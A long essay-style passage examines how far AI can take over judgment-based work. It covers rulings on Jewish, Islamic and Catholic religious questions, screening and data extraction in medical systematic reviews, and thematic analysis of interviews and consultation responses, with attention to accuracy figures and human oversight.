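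Rabbis reach similar conclusions. The law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement voted 18 to 0 to approve Nevins's legal opinion, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019). In *Artificial Intelligence*, he summarizes his view that machines may help people make momentous decisions, but a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death. He was writing before chatbots were common, about autonomous machines of every kind. Tzohar comes closer to the present question in *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, which holds that AI may serve as an information bank but that its rulings have no standing in Jewish law. A rabbi may use it to find sources and to compare his view with his colleagues'.

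### Would a more accurate system qualify?

Some of these objections could stop applying as AI improves. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta says that AI answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, and that no current application matches a mufti's flexibility. Developers could try to fix these problems. But greater accuracy would not give software the other qualities Dar Al-Ifta requires of a mufti, who must be a Muslim, legally accountable, trustworthy and morally sound because he represents the Prophet in conveying rulings.

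An objection about the person asking falls somewhere between the two. Raskin argues in *AI Paskening Halacha* that a rabbi must know the sources, the facts of the question and how to apply the law to this particular person, including how observant she is. AI can help with the sources but struggles to judge the person. A chatbot could ask her about herself, and some people type things they would never tell their rabbi. But it would have only what she chose to type, while a rabbi who has known her family for twenty years may notice what she left out.

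In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*, the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham discusses software that could replace the rabbis who decide questions of Jewish law. He sees no objection in principle to a machine issuing rulings. In his view, if ruling is an attempt to find the right answer rather than an exercise of formally binding authority, the test is whether the software gets the law right. Someone who also wants guidance or a human relationship can still go to a rabbi, but that preference doesn't disqualify the software.

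A questioner on his website replied with the Talmudic principle that the law is "not in heaven." In the story behind it, Rabbi Eliezer is outvoted on a point of law, and a voice from heaven announces that he is right. Rabbi Joshua answers with this phrase from Deuteronomy, and the majority's ruling stands. The questioner in *Halakhic Ruling by AI* takes this to mean that God gave the law to human beings, so their honest understanding prevails even when it misses the objective truth.

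If that is right, accuracy cannot qualify a machine, since the losing side in the story had the most accurate source imaginable. But the story is about how rabbis settle disputes among themselves, and the woman with the doubtful chicken is not part of one. If the software reliably tells her what human rabbis have ruled about such chickens, she is still following human judgment. The objection is much stronger when no rabbi has ruled on a case like hers and the system has to extend the law on its own.

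Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* considers another objection, that a posek (someone who rules on Jewish law) needs divine help, which God would give to a rabbi but not to an AI. No test of the software could confirm or refute this, so even a perfect score on past rulings would be irrelevant to someone who believes it.

### A fatwa service and a Catholic chatbot

Dubai has tried two designs. In 2019, its Islamic affairs department launched Virtual Ifta, which answered questions by online chat in place of a scholar on the telephone. It could answer only about 205 questions, all on prayer, according to The Financial Express' *Dubai launches world’s first fatwa service using artificial intelligence*. The department dropped it within two years. Pimentel's *Chat GPMufti* attributes this to a shift towards business uses of AI and mentions no scandal or wrong answer.

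The current service puts muftis between the software and the public. Alnada's *Dubai's Islamic Affairs Department Uses AI for Accurate Religious Guidance* describes the steps:

1. A closed AI system drafts an answer from past fatwas and approved legal sources, covering several schools of law.
2. Trained muftis review the draft, and write new fatwas on issues that nobody has addressed before.
3. Specialists audit the result.
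4. Complex questions go to the official fatwa service, where muftis discuss the evidence together.

The new design can take on far more than 205 questions about prayer because muftis are meant to catch the mistakes, but Alnada's account includes no figures on how often they change a draft.

Qatar's religious affairs ministry has a similar service on Islamweb, its website, which is more than twenty years old. Gulf Times' *Awqaf launches live fatwas service on Islamweb* reports that the service draws on an archive of hundreds of thousands of fatwas and that scholars oversee the output. The same archive feeds FatwaTok, an app that shows younger users short fatwas in an endless scroll. Scholars formally review every fatwa the app publishes, according to Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches AI-powered fatwa app FatwaTok*. But if a fatwa applies the law to one person's circumstances, a reviewer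 can confirm that it was sound for the person who originally asked without knowing whether it suits someone who sees it in the app years later.

Magisterium AI, the best-known Catholic tool, is named after the Church's teaching office but made by a company called Longbeard. USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* reports that in April 2024 it drew on more than 5,700 official documents and 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. Brasch's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* reports that by July 2025 it had 27,000 documents, and that Longbeard claimed up to 100,000 monthly users. Father Michael Baggot, a professor in Rome, says in National Catholic Register's *Magisterium AI* that the restricted collection makes the tool "much less prone" to misleading answers than general chatbots. It also links to the official documents, so readers can check them.

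Its makers say that it refers people to church teaching and does not produce moral interpretations of its own, according to Digital Watch's *Church leaders question who should guide moral answers*. That is a reasonable aim when the Church has answered a question in one clear sentence, but a system that combines a council decree, a papal interview and a journal article into one paragraph must weigh them against each other. China Christian Daily's *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a conference where a priest, Father Ang, listed ranking sources by date and authority as one of the tool's challenges. Date and authority can conflict, since a remark the pope made last month is newer than a council decree but carries much less weight.

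General chatbots also answer religious questions, usually with a disclaimer. *The Robot Rabbi* reports that when Ezra Brand asked ChatGPT-5 to act as his rabbi, it declined to give a binding ruling and offered to be a research assistant. A writer for J. Weekly asked a chatbot how Jewish law might permit using the writer's only exit. In nine seconds it produced 327 words with four options, the last of which was to consult an Orthodox rabbi. The writer remarks that the answer would have seemed final to someone who didn't know better, which suggests that a disclaimer has little effect when it follows three confident solutions.

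### What pastors and churchgoers want

In November and December 2025, the American research firm Barna surveyed 442 US Protestant pastors and 1,514 US adults online, and published results on AI and the Bible in 2026. Mbah reports in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* that 94% of the pastors, 83% of practising Christians and 74% of all adults worried about AI misinterpreting scripture. These figures don't measure how often AI gets a passage wrong.

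Yet few pastors want AI to keep away from hard questions. Only 5% said it should refuse to answer questions about disputed passages. When Barna asked how AI should handle a passage with more than one established interpretation, pastors and churchgoers gave very different answers:

| What AI should do | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main interpretations without choosing one | 60% | 26% |
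| Say which interpretation is best or correct | 10% | 26% |
| Present only the most widely accepted one | 5% | about 20% |
| Avoid interpreting the passage | 9% | 19% |

Nearly half of the practising Christians wanted a single answer, compared with 15% of the pastors. Pastors have an interest in people not getting their answers from a machine. According to Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds* (2026), Barna also found that about a third of practising Christians think AI's spiritual advice can be as good as a pastor's, which could worry pastors. But Barna suggests that pastors are asking AI to do what they do themselves when they compare several commentaries before writing a sermon.

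Protestant principles don't give the pastors final authority over this question. If every believer may read for herself, she may presumably also decide to trust a commentary, a pastor or a chatbot. The pastors could answer that she can only decide well if she knows that interpretations differ, and a chatbot that gives her only one doesn't show her that.

The groups also differed on how AI should express uncertainty, though both most often chose showing several interpretations side by side. The pastors' second choice was citing the scholars who disagree (32%), while practising Christians' was adding caveats or disclaimers (21%). Barna's Daniel Copeland observes, in Mbah's report, that readers can follow a citation to the disagreement itself, but learn from a caveat only that it exists.

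### Wider access and hidden disagreement

Longbeard's founder, Matthew Sanders, wants to make church teaching available to anyone in their own language, according to *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025). A nurse in Manila who wonders what her church teaches about feeding tubes might otherwise need a library, some knowledge of Latin and a priest's help. Father Ang pointed out that AI can also find discussions of a concept that never use the reader's keyword, so someone who asks about burnout might find what the desert monks wrote about *acedia*, a listless despair at one's work. A user who tested Magisterium AI for Window Light found it fairly successful at short summaries of Catholic teaching.

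Even Islamic authorities who forbid AI fatwas accept much of this. In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's grand mufti, ‘Ayyad, wants AI to help people find authentic sources, get past language barriers, explore scholars' differing opinions and prepare their questions for a mufti. He is more worried about answers that sound certain. An AI response may overlook a difference between schools of law, or combine opinions from separate contexts into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would endorse.

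Suppose a man in a rage tells his wife three times in one breath that she is divorced, and the next morning asks a chatbot whether they are still married. Most classical Sunni jurists would count three divorces, which he cannot revoke. A minority would count only one, which he could revoke, as do the laws of several modern Muslim countries. Many jurists would also want to know how angry he was. The chatbot could give the majority view with accurate citations, and the couple might separate for good without learning that a mufti in their own city would have given them a different answer.

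Magisterium AI has faced the same complaint. The Catholic Church ordains only men as priests, but a critic in National Catholic Reporter points out that it had not settled whether women could be deacons, a lower rank of clergy. Magisterium AI's answers treated the question as settled. They implied that Pope Francis's statements about women priests also covered deacons, and they mixed official documents with opinions from particular journals. The complaint holds whichever side one takes, though the critic clearly cares about the outcome. Under the Church's own rules, only the teaching office can settle such a question, but a company's software presented it as settled to anyone who asked, in some 28 languages.

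A summary can also be accurate but leave out the argument. In *Read It Yourself*, the biblical scholar Clayville (2026) had Claude summarise *Magnifica Humanitas* and found the result accurate enough to get a student through a seminar. But the encyclical's first chapter covers 135 years of Catholic social teaching before mentioning computers, and Claude trimmed it as preamble. Clayville thinks the chapter *is* the argument, because it shows that AI raises an old question that the Church already has principles for. A good summary is still a gain for most readers, who would never have opened the encyclical, but some of her students would have read it if the chatbot hadn't been there.

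Specialists and libraries hid disagreement long before chatbots did. *AI as Superscholar*, an essay for theological librarians, raises the concern that every decision to buy or discard a book favours some voices over others. AI trained mostly on digitised English-language theology will repeat that bias, but people could also use it to find neglected authors. Magisterium AI may well draw on more interpretations of a passage than a parish priest with one shelf of commentaries.

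Telling the system to list the main interpretations, as most pastors want, would help the nurse and the divorced couple, but somebody still has to decide which interpretations are the main ones. On infant baptism, a list for American Protestants would certainly include the Baptist and Presbyterian positions, and might leave out the Quakers, who don't baptise anyone with water. A Catholic developer could consult the magisterium about what belongs on the list, and Dubai's service has its approved sources. A developer building for Protestants in general has no such body to ask, so the company decides which churches' positions to include.

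## How much of a systematic review can be handed to AI?

Medical researchers have written rules for deciding which texts belong in a synthesis and how much weight each should get. They apply these rules in systematic reviews, in which a team uses a repeatable method to gather every study it can find on one question, then works out what the studies show together. Doctors and health ministries rely on the results. Many reviews take over a year, so there is an obvious case for giving some of the work to AI.

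Suppose a team wants to know whether vitamin D prevents falls in people over 65. It writes down its rules before it starts, so that it can't adjust them later to suit the results. Only some stages of the work have a right answer that everyone would accept:

| Stage | In the vitamin D review | Is there an agreed right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Decide which people, doses and kinds of fall to cover | No |
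| Search | Write queries for several databases | Partly: a good query finds the trials the team already knows, but nobody has the full list |
| Screening | Discard irrelevant abstracts, then read the remaining papers in full | Usually |
| Data extraction | Copy out how many people fell in each group | Usually, if the paper states it plainly |
| Risk of bias | Judge whether flaws in a trial could have distorted its result | Seldom: there are detailed guidelines, but experts apply them differently |
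| Combining results | Average the trials, giving the more precise ones more weight | For the arithmetic, but not for which trials are similar enough to average |
| Grading certainty | Rate confidence in the finding from high to very low | No |

Even screening and extraction have hard cases. A team might have to decide whether to include a trial that enrolled people aged 60 and over, with an average age of 74. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) draws on a review in which pairs of trained people extracted data from 536 papers, and it puts their average agreement at 74%. No software could agree 95% of the time with both members of a pair who agreed with each other only 74% of the time.

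### The otto-SR study

The boldest claims for automation concern otto-SR, an LLM-based system from the University of Toronto. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) reported that it outperformed "traditional dual human workflows" at screening and extraction. In two days, it then reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, the best-known publisher of health reviews, which Cao equates to about 12 work-years.

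In screening, sensitivity (or recall) is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible studies that the screener discards. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because eligible studies are rare. If 50 of 5,000 records are eligible, a program that discards every record is 99% accurate but misses all 50 eligible studies.

The team tested screening on 32,357 records from five reviews, and extraction on 4,495 data points from seven. A revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* gives these results:

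| | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction: accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

If 50 of 5,000 records were eligible studies, otto-SR would miss about two of them and human reviewers would miss about nine. But otto-SR would also leave the team with about ten more irrelevant papers than human reviewers would.

The human reviewers in the otto-SR test were graduate-level researchers, and they did worse than reviewers in some other studies. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial in which a single person screening abstracts missed 13% of relevant studies. The otto-SR reviewers missed 18%, although they used a dual workflow, which is supposed to catch more. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since a team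 that screens both abstracts and full papers can miss a study at either stage. Still, the size of the software's lead depends heavily on which reviewers it is compared with.

The software's screening was scored against the original reviews' decisions, so if the reviewers had overlooked an eligible trial, software that found it would have lost marks.

When otto-SR reran the 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original authors' 64. Any studies published after the original searches would be updates, not human oversights. The new data made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. According to the revised abstract, two people verified the screening and extraction before these calculations, so the changed findings came from software and reviewers together. Cao's conference abstract of May 2026, under the same title, doesn't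 mention this check and claims "superhuman performance".

The software wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, but the interquartile range of 0 to 0.25 implies that about three of the 12 reviews lost at least one.

Outsiders can't easily check how well otto-SR performs. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the team had not released the system publicly as of 2026. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane launches adaptive platform study to evaluate AI tools for evidence synthesis* reports that Cochrane has complained of methodological limitations in many evaluations of AI review tools. Otto-SR used models such as GPT-4.1, which is several generations old, so a version built on current models might well do better.

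### Other tests of screening

Results vary widely across other studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews. At the abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 kept between 77% and 89%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Llama 4 Scout kept 80% of the eligible studies and Llama 3.3 only 67.5%, so the reviewers did not let either model exclude studies on its own.

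Some of this variation comes from the instructions. *PARIS* (2026) reports that 18 LLMs, tested on three reviews, cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%. The results depended strongly on the wording of the eligibility criteria. If "older adults" can mean over 60 or over 65, the model has to pick one, and its choice affects every record it screens.

*The 52.7% Problem*, a blog post from June 2026, discusses a harder benchmark built from 442 reviews in Nature Portfolio journals. The benchmark includes studies that look eligible but break one of the review's rules, and the post calls AI agents "alarmingly unreliable" at choosing the right studies. Such near misses are uncommon among 5,000 search results, so a model could handle them badly and still have excellent specificity.

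### Extracting data and judging bias

The best evidence on extraction comes from a comparison made during six reviews. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested two procedures on 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies. People did all the work in one, while in the other a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. Adjudicators then assessed the answers from both without knowing which procedure had produced them.

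The AI-assisted procedure was 91.0% accurate and the human-only one 89.0%. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%, and the AI-assisted procedure saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Its two-point lead in accuracy is much smaller than otto-SR's 13 points, mainly because the human-only reviewers here did better than those in the otto-SR test. The result also applies to Claude plus a checker, not to Claude alone.

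The two procedures gave different answers 22.8% of the time. Their error rates, 9.0% and 11.0%, can explain at most 20 percentage points of that disagreement. On these figures, the answers differed but were both acceptable in at least 2.8% of cases, or roughly 260 pieces of data, so even copying numbers out of a paper sometimes requires interpretation.

Averages can also hide particular weaknesses. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, AI was 92% accurate on average across 23 kinds of data from Covid studies. It always identified the country of each study correctly, but it was right only 57.6% of the time about how long after infection people had joined the studies. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3, on orthopaedic papers. Most of their errors were omissions of minor details,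 such as the range around an average, but some were more serious. The models attached a surgical technique to the wrong operation, confusing a patient's first surgery with a later repair.

For risk of bias, otto-SR's agreement with the reference ratings was 0.98 for randomised trials and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *PARIS* cites another test in which LLMs matched experts on 84.5% to 89.5% of individual judgments about 30 trials. These are good results, but matching an expert's judgment about risk of bias doesn't prove a model correct, because two experts may disagree about whether it matters that 15% of the participants dropped out.

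There is much less evidence on combining results and grading certainty. A slide by two of the people behind the field's main guidelines contains only the sentence "Summarisation is not synthesis".

### What the publishers have agreed

Those guidelines are called RAISE, for Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, the source of that slide, more than 30 authors contributed after a survey with 164 responses. They published one paper in September 2024, expanded it to three in summer 2025 and have updated the set twice since. A US National Academies webinar, *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026), presented the updated version in April.

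The first RAISE paper divides responsibility among the people involved. Developers should say when a tool works well and when it doesn't, methodologists should test it impartially, and organisations that produce reviews should set clear standards. Review authors remain responsible for their reviews. The other two papers cover how to build and test tools and how to choose and use them.

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence endorsed RAISE's aims in the joint statement by Flemyng and colleagues. The statement does not rule out AI at any stage of a review, but authors must be able to demonstrate that using it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They are accountable for the content and for the decision to use AI, and should use it with human oversight.

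Authors must also report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". The statement lists decisions about eligibility, extraction, risk of bias, combining studies, certainty and plain-language summaries, where models' tendency to overgeneralise could do harm. Authors don't generally have to report help with spelling and grammar. For the AI they do report, they should name the tool, its version and the dates they used it, justify using it, and disclose any financial interest in it.

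Because the standard includes the word "suggests", an author would have to report a tool even if a person made the final decision. Other rules leave room to omit the tool in that case. If the same standard applied to planning, a council would have to disclose that software had proposed counting forty conditional letters as support.

The statement does not specify how many outputs a person must check. According to *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026), RAISE currently recommends "proceed with mitigations" for every LLM tool, which means that review authors must either verify the tool's output or validate the tool within their own review. Thomas and Hair explain that verification means checking that the outputs are correct, and suits tasks like drafting text. Validation means testing whether the tool works well enough on the review at hand,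 and applies to screening, extraction and appraisal.

Authors should reject a tool if, for example, the only evidence for it comes from its developer or nobody can audit its decisions. Flemyng adds that authors who take responsibility, demonstrate rigour and report fully have met the expectation of human oversight, which is at its core about "intentionality and accountability". A team could therefore comply without having a person check each abstract.

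### How people check the work

The traditional safeguard is to have two people do the same task separately and then settle their differences. Cochrane's standards require this for extracting outcome data. AI can take the place of one of the two people. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, suggest that one person and one AI tool extract the data, and a second person reconciles the results. In their test, 4% of the data extracted by AI was made up, which a comparison with the first person's extraction should often reveal. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, kept both people and tested GPT-5 as an addition.

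Another arrangement reduces the human work by using two models and sending a person only the records on which they disagree. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) did this with models from DeepSeek and Mistral, but also sent a person borderline records and those without an abstract. It warns that models may make the same mistakes. If each model misses 5% of 200 eligible studies and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same study once in every two reviews, on average. If they always miss the same studies, each review will lose ten, and no person will see them because the models agreed.

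Another option is to check a random sample of the records the software discarded. This is a good way to detect software that is performing badly, but a poor way to find a rare mistake. Suppose the software discards 4,900 of the 5,000 records on vitamin D, and the team checks 300 of the discarded records and finds no eligible trial. If 47 eligible trials were hidden among the 4,900, a random sample of 300 would still miss all of them about one time in 20. If only two were hidden, the team would need to check about 3,800 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

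Some teams have software rank the records by likely relevance, then read from the top until they meet a stopping rule. *PARIS* notes that statistical stopping rules trade extra reading against the risk of missing something. A rule might let the team stop once it is 95% confident of having found 95% of the eligible trials, but it counts every trial equally, regardless of size. Suppose a review has 20 eligible trials, 19 with 100 participants each and one with 3,000. A team that misses the large one has found 95% of the trials but only 39% of the participants.

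### What counts as good enough

Cochrane's CESAR project is testing AI tools in about 15 of Cochrane's own review updates. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes how the project compares people alone, people with AI and AI alone, and reruns the automated tasks ten times in a day to see whether the results change. Of 48 submissions, Cochrane shortlisted nine, including otto-SR, and chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge.

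Independence is hard to achieve in a small field. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of the institutions he works with, has a stake in Nested Knowledge, though he has no personal ties to the company. Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it* reports that a Cochrane journal invited Nested Knowledge's developers to describe their tool, then retracted their article over conflicts of interest.

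According to Flemyng, CESAR will drop a tool if its estimated sensitivity is below 80% for screening or 92% for extraction. These thresholds are based partly on a survey of what people in the field expect. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study of live reviews, sensitivity for extraction was 86.5% for people alone and 89.4% for people with AI. If CESAR measures sensitivity the same way, neither would meet the 92% threshold.

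There is a reason to ask for more accuracy from software than from people. Hundreds of review teams using the same tool would repeat its mistakes, as would courts that all consult one model. A kind of clinical trial that the tool handles badly could disappear from all the teams' reviews. Asking more of software could still be a double standard, since Cochrane acknowledges in *How is Cochrane advancing responsible AI for evidence synthesis?* that people are rarely 100% accurate. Cochrane also said in 2025 that there was no consensus on how accurate AI needs to be.

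### Should oversight shrink to an audit?

Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, give the example of an urgent review of climate and health for national policymakers. If an AI tool performs acceptably, it could decide on abstracts itself, as long as it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. Otherwise, it should only make suggestions. This resembles Volokh's law firm, which stops checking a junior lawyer's drafts once they have been good for long enough.

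There is a good case for letting the software's decisions stand. On otto-SR's figures, reviewers who overruled the software at every disagreement would miss more studies than if they had left it alone. Delay is also a problem, because doctors may keep using an outdated review until the new one is finished.

People would be more useful if a record were kept whenever either they or the software selected it. If their misses are independent, on the same figures they would together lose only 0.6% of the eligible studies (0.033 × 0.183), compared with 3.3% for the software alone. For the vitamin D review, this would save one or two of the 50 studies, but each person would have to read 5,000 abstracts, which takes about 42 hours at half a minute each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which studies would be saved, which nobody can know beforehand.

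Authors are accountable for their review, but they can answer for a screening tool without rereading everything if they have good evidence of how it performs on reviews like theirs. Published evidence is often not that good. The title of a June 2026 survey of the field sums up its findings: *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), "but rarely with verifiable safeguards".

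Rare errors are a better reason to keep people involved, although they don't justify checking everything equally. The vitamin D team could let software discard the thousands of abstracts about bone scans and rats, then compare the remaining list of trials with trial registers and earlier reviews to see whether a large trial is missing. Two people could still extract the outcome data from all 50 eligible trials. Most of the human effort would then go to the steps where a single mistake could change the conclusion.

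An audit is least useful for judging bias and grading certainty. It can show that software rated the evidence "moderate" where an expert panel would have said "low", but not that the panel was right. The review's authors have to give their own reasons for the rating, so at least one of them has to know the trials well enough to defend it.

For now, these tools may not even save time. Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, a 2026 column by Cochrane's editor-in-chief, says that the whole process has so far taken longer with AI, because both the tools and their users need long training. AI could still save 41 minutes on each study's data if setting up the tool takes more time than it saves overall. The column proposes using AI instead to build shared databases, such as one of all malaria trials, which people would verify once and many review teams could use. A shared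 database would justify much more careful checking than any single review could manage. It would also need that checking, because an error in it would reach every review that used it.

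## Can software find the themes in what people say?

Thematic analysis is a common way of turning interviews, letters or survey comments into findings. A researcher reads the material, attaches short labels called codes to passages, and groups the codes into themes, which are patterns that recur across many people. In interviews about leaving hospital, she might give "nobody told me when the taxi was coming" and "I heard it from the cleaner" the code "not informed". That code could go under a theme called "poor communication" or one called "being treated like a parcel". The themes are not written down anywhere for her to look up, unlike the number of people who fell in a vitamin D trial.

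### Two ideas of what a theme is

Many researchers treat themes as categories that any trained person should apply the same way. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers read a sample of responses (the department advises 100 to 200), agree on a list of themes called a codebook, then decide which themes each remaining response mentions. If two people code the same responses separately, their agreement shows how reliable the coding is.

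Percentage agreement overstates how consistently two coders apply a rare theme. Suppose each coder finds the theme "taxis" in 10 of 100 interviews, but only five interviews are on both lists. They agree on 90 interviews, five with the theme and 85 without it. They would agree on 82 by chance, because both leave most interviews unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is observed agreement and *e* is chance agreement. Here kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, which is only "moderate" agreement on a commonly used scale.

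The department also reviews an earlier experiment by Kirsten and colleagues, in which kappa between people ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 and fell as the codebooks got longer. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on simple tasks and 0.56 on complex ones. In another experiment, by Gilardi and colleagues, two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 97% of the time, while trained annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time. ChatGPT was therefore more consistent than the annotators, but that doesn't mean its labels were correct.

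The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke have a different approach, called reflexive thematic analysis, in which the researcher makes the themes by engaging with the material. In Glessmer's (2026) summary, the researcher's subjectivity is a resource, and coding can never be accurate because "meaning is not fixed within data". A researcher who once spent a night on a trolley in a corridor might hear patients describe being treated like parcels, where a hospital manager might hear them describe poor communication. Someone using a codebook would see this disagreement as a reliability problem, whereas a reflexive researcher would ask how well each of them explains and supports her interpretation. On this view, combining reflexive analysis with a search for the correct coding is incoherent.

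### The open letter and the replies

In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries object to AI in this kind of work. They call it "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. Glessmer (2026) lists their three reasons in an earlier post: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs people to do it, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content.

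The first reason resembles Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection to the syntax monster, and it is strongest when the software supplies the theme. The second is nearly a matter of definition. If reflexive analysis means a person's engagement with what other people have said, software can't do it, however good it becomes. But that doesn't obviously rule out software that finds every interview mentioning a taxi. The third would count against any use of generative AI, whether or not it involves interviews. The signatories call it more ethical than methodological, though they see the three as connected.

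Several replies followed in 2026. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but doesn't think they justify rejecting every use. She would distinguish analysis led by AI from analysis led by people, and ask who has epistemic authority in each. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that total rejection could isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI is not a single method and that researchers can download and configure many of the models. They think these models suit qualitative work because they take account of context. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* also opposes a categorical ban.

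Greenhalgh's distinction seems the most useful, because the order of work matters a great deal. A researcher who has read her 40 interviews and drafted the parcel theme could ask an LLM for passages that contradict it, then reread those passages herself. She would still make the themes herself, and probably make them better. If she asks for themes before reading anything, she may spend the rest of the project looking for the themes the model suggested. The signatories could reply that few busy researchers will read the interviews first once they can start by asking for themes. An experiment could test that prediction.

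### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Researchers who do accept codebooks face a different problem, which is that an LLM's coding errors can be biased. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, had LLMs code transcripts of interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The models' errors varied systematically with the characteristics of the people interviewed. Such errors can produce a false finding even when the coding is highly accurate overall.

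Suppose researchers interview 500 mothers and 500 fathers in a refugee camp, and 150 in each group say they hope a child will become a teacher. The software misses 25 of those mothers, perhaps because they expressed the hope indirectly, and wrongly counts 25 fathers who never expressed it. It classifies 95% of each group correctly, but it reports that 25% of mothers and 35% of fathers have this hope. Researchers could then publish a difference between the groups that doesn't exist.

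The reported share of people who express a theme is *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*, where *p* is the true share, *m* is the share of those people the software misses, and *a* is the share of everyone else to whom it wrongly gives the theme. Two groups with equal true shares will get equal reported shares if *m* and *a* are the same for both. If either rate differs between the groups, the software can create a gap or hide a real one. Interviewing 50,000 parents would leave the gap at ten points and make it look more certain.

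To find out whether this is happening, researchers need people to code a good sample of the interviews. Ashwin and colleagues argue that researchers would then probably do better to train a simpler model on that sample than to use an LLM. In their tests, the simpler models made fewer errors, and those errors were less biased. The LLMs they tested were from the generation of ChatGPT and Llama 2, so current ones might well outperform the simpler models, but researchers would still need the human coding to check.

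According to the Department for Transport, a 2025 version of the study found no consistent pattern across groups, codes and models. This is only partly reassuring, because if women are undercounted in one theme and men in another, an average over all themes may look fair while both findings are wrong.

### Software that makes the themes

Applying a codebook is easier to automate and score than finding the themes. Some developers are trying to automate the harder task too, and go beyond themes to grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from their material instead of testing one they started with. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) cites several such systems. LOGOS, by Pi, Yang and Nguyen, is meant to automate the whole grounded theory process. AcademiaOS also automates grounded theory development, and Auto-TA uses several LLM agents to carry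 out a thematic analysis.

Developers can score a system's themes by comparing them with a list made by people, as two studies cited by the Department for Transport did. In one, a tool called DECOTA found 80% to 100% of the human themes, depending on the survey question. In the other, which compared 20 LLMs, the share ranged from 46% to 80%.

These scores have no proper human benchmark. The department looked for studies comparing codebooks that separate human teams had made from the same material, and found none. A system that finds 75% of one team's themes is doing very well if two human teams would share only 70% of their themes, but not if they would share 95%.

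The department's own Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) and human analysts looked for themes without seeing each other's work, and CAT found 75% of the analysts' themes. Half of CAT's themes matched none of the analysts'. The test could not show whether these were inventions, real themes the analysts overlooked, or themes they noticed but thought unimportant. Both figures also depend on an LLM's imperfect judgment of which themes matched.

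A theory is even harder to score, because it has to explain why something happens. Two researchers could agree that patients feel treated like parcels but disagree about whether the cause is a shortage of nurses or a target for emptying beds. Comparing their lists of themes would not reveal that disagreement.

### How Consult works

The UK government uses both halves of the process in Consult, the tool that sorted responses to the water review. Its developer is the Incubator for AI, a team inside government. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe the steps:

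1. Software groups similar answers to each question, using all the responses, and produces a long list of themes. It then condenses this into a short list.
2. Officials who work on the policy read both lists, with example responses for each theme. They can ask for themes to be added, merged, split or reworded, and the process repeats until they sign the list off.
3. An LLM reads each response and marks which of the approved themes it contains. The developers call this mapping.
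4. A reviewer sees the response next to a list of tick boxes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and changes any she disagrees with.
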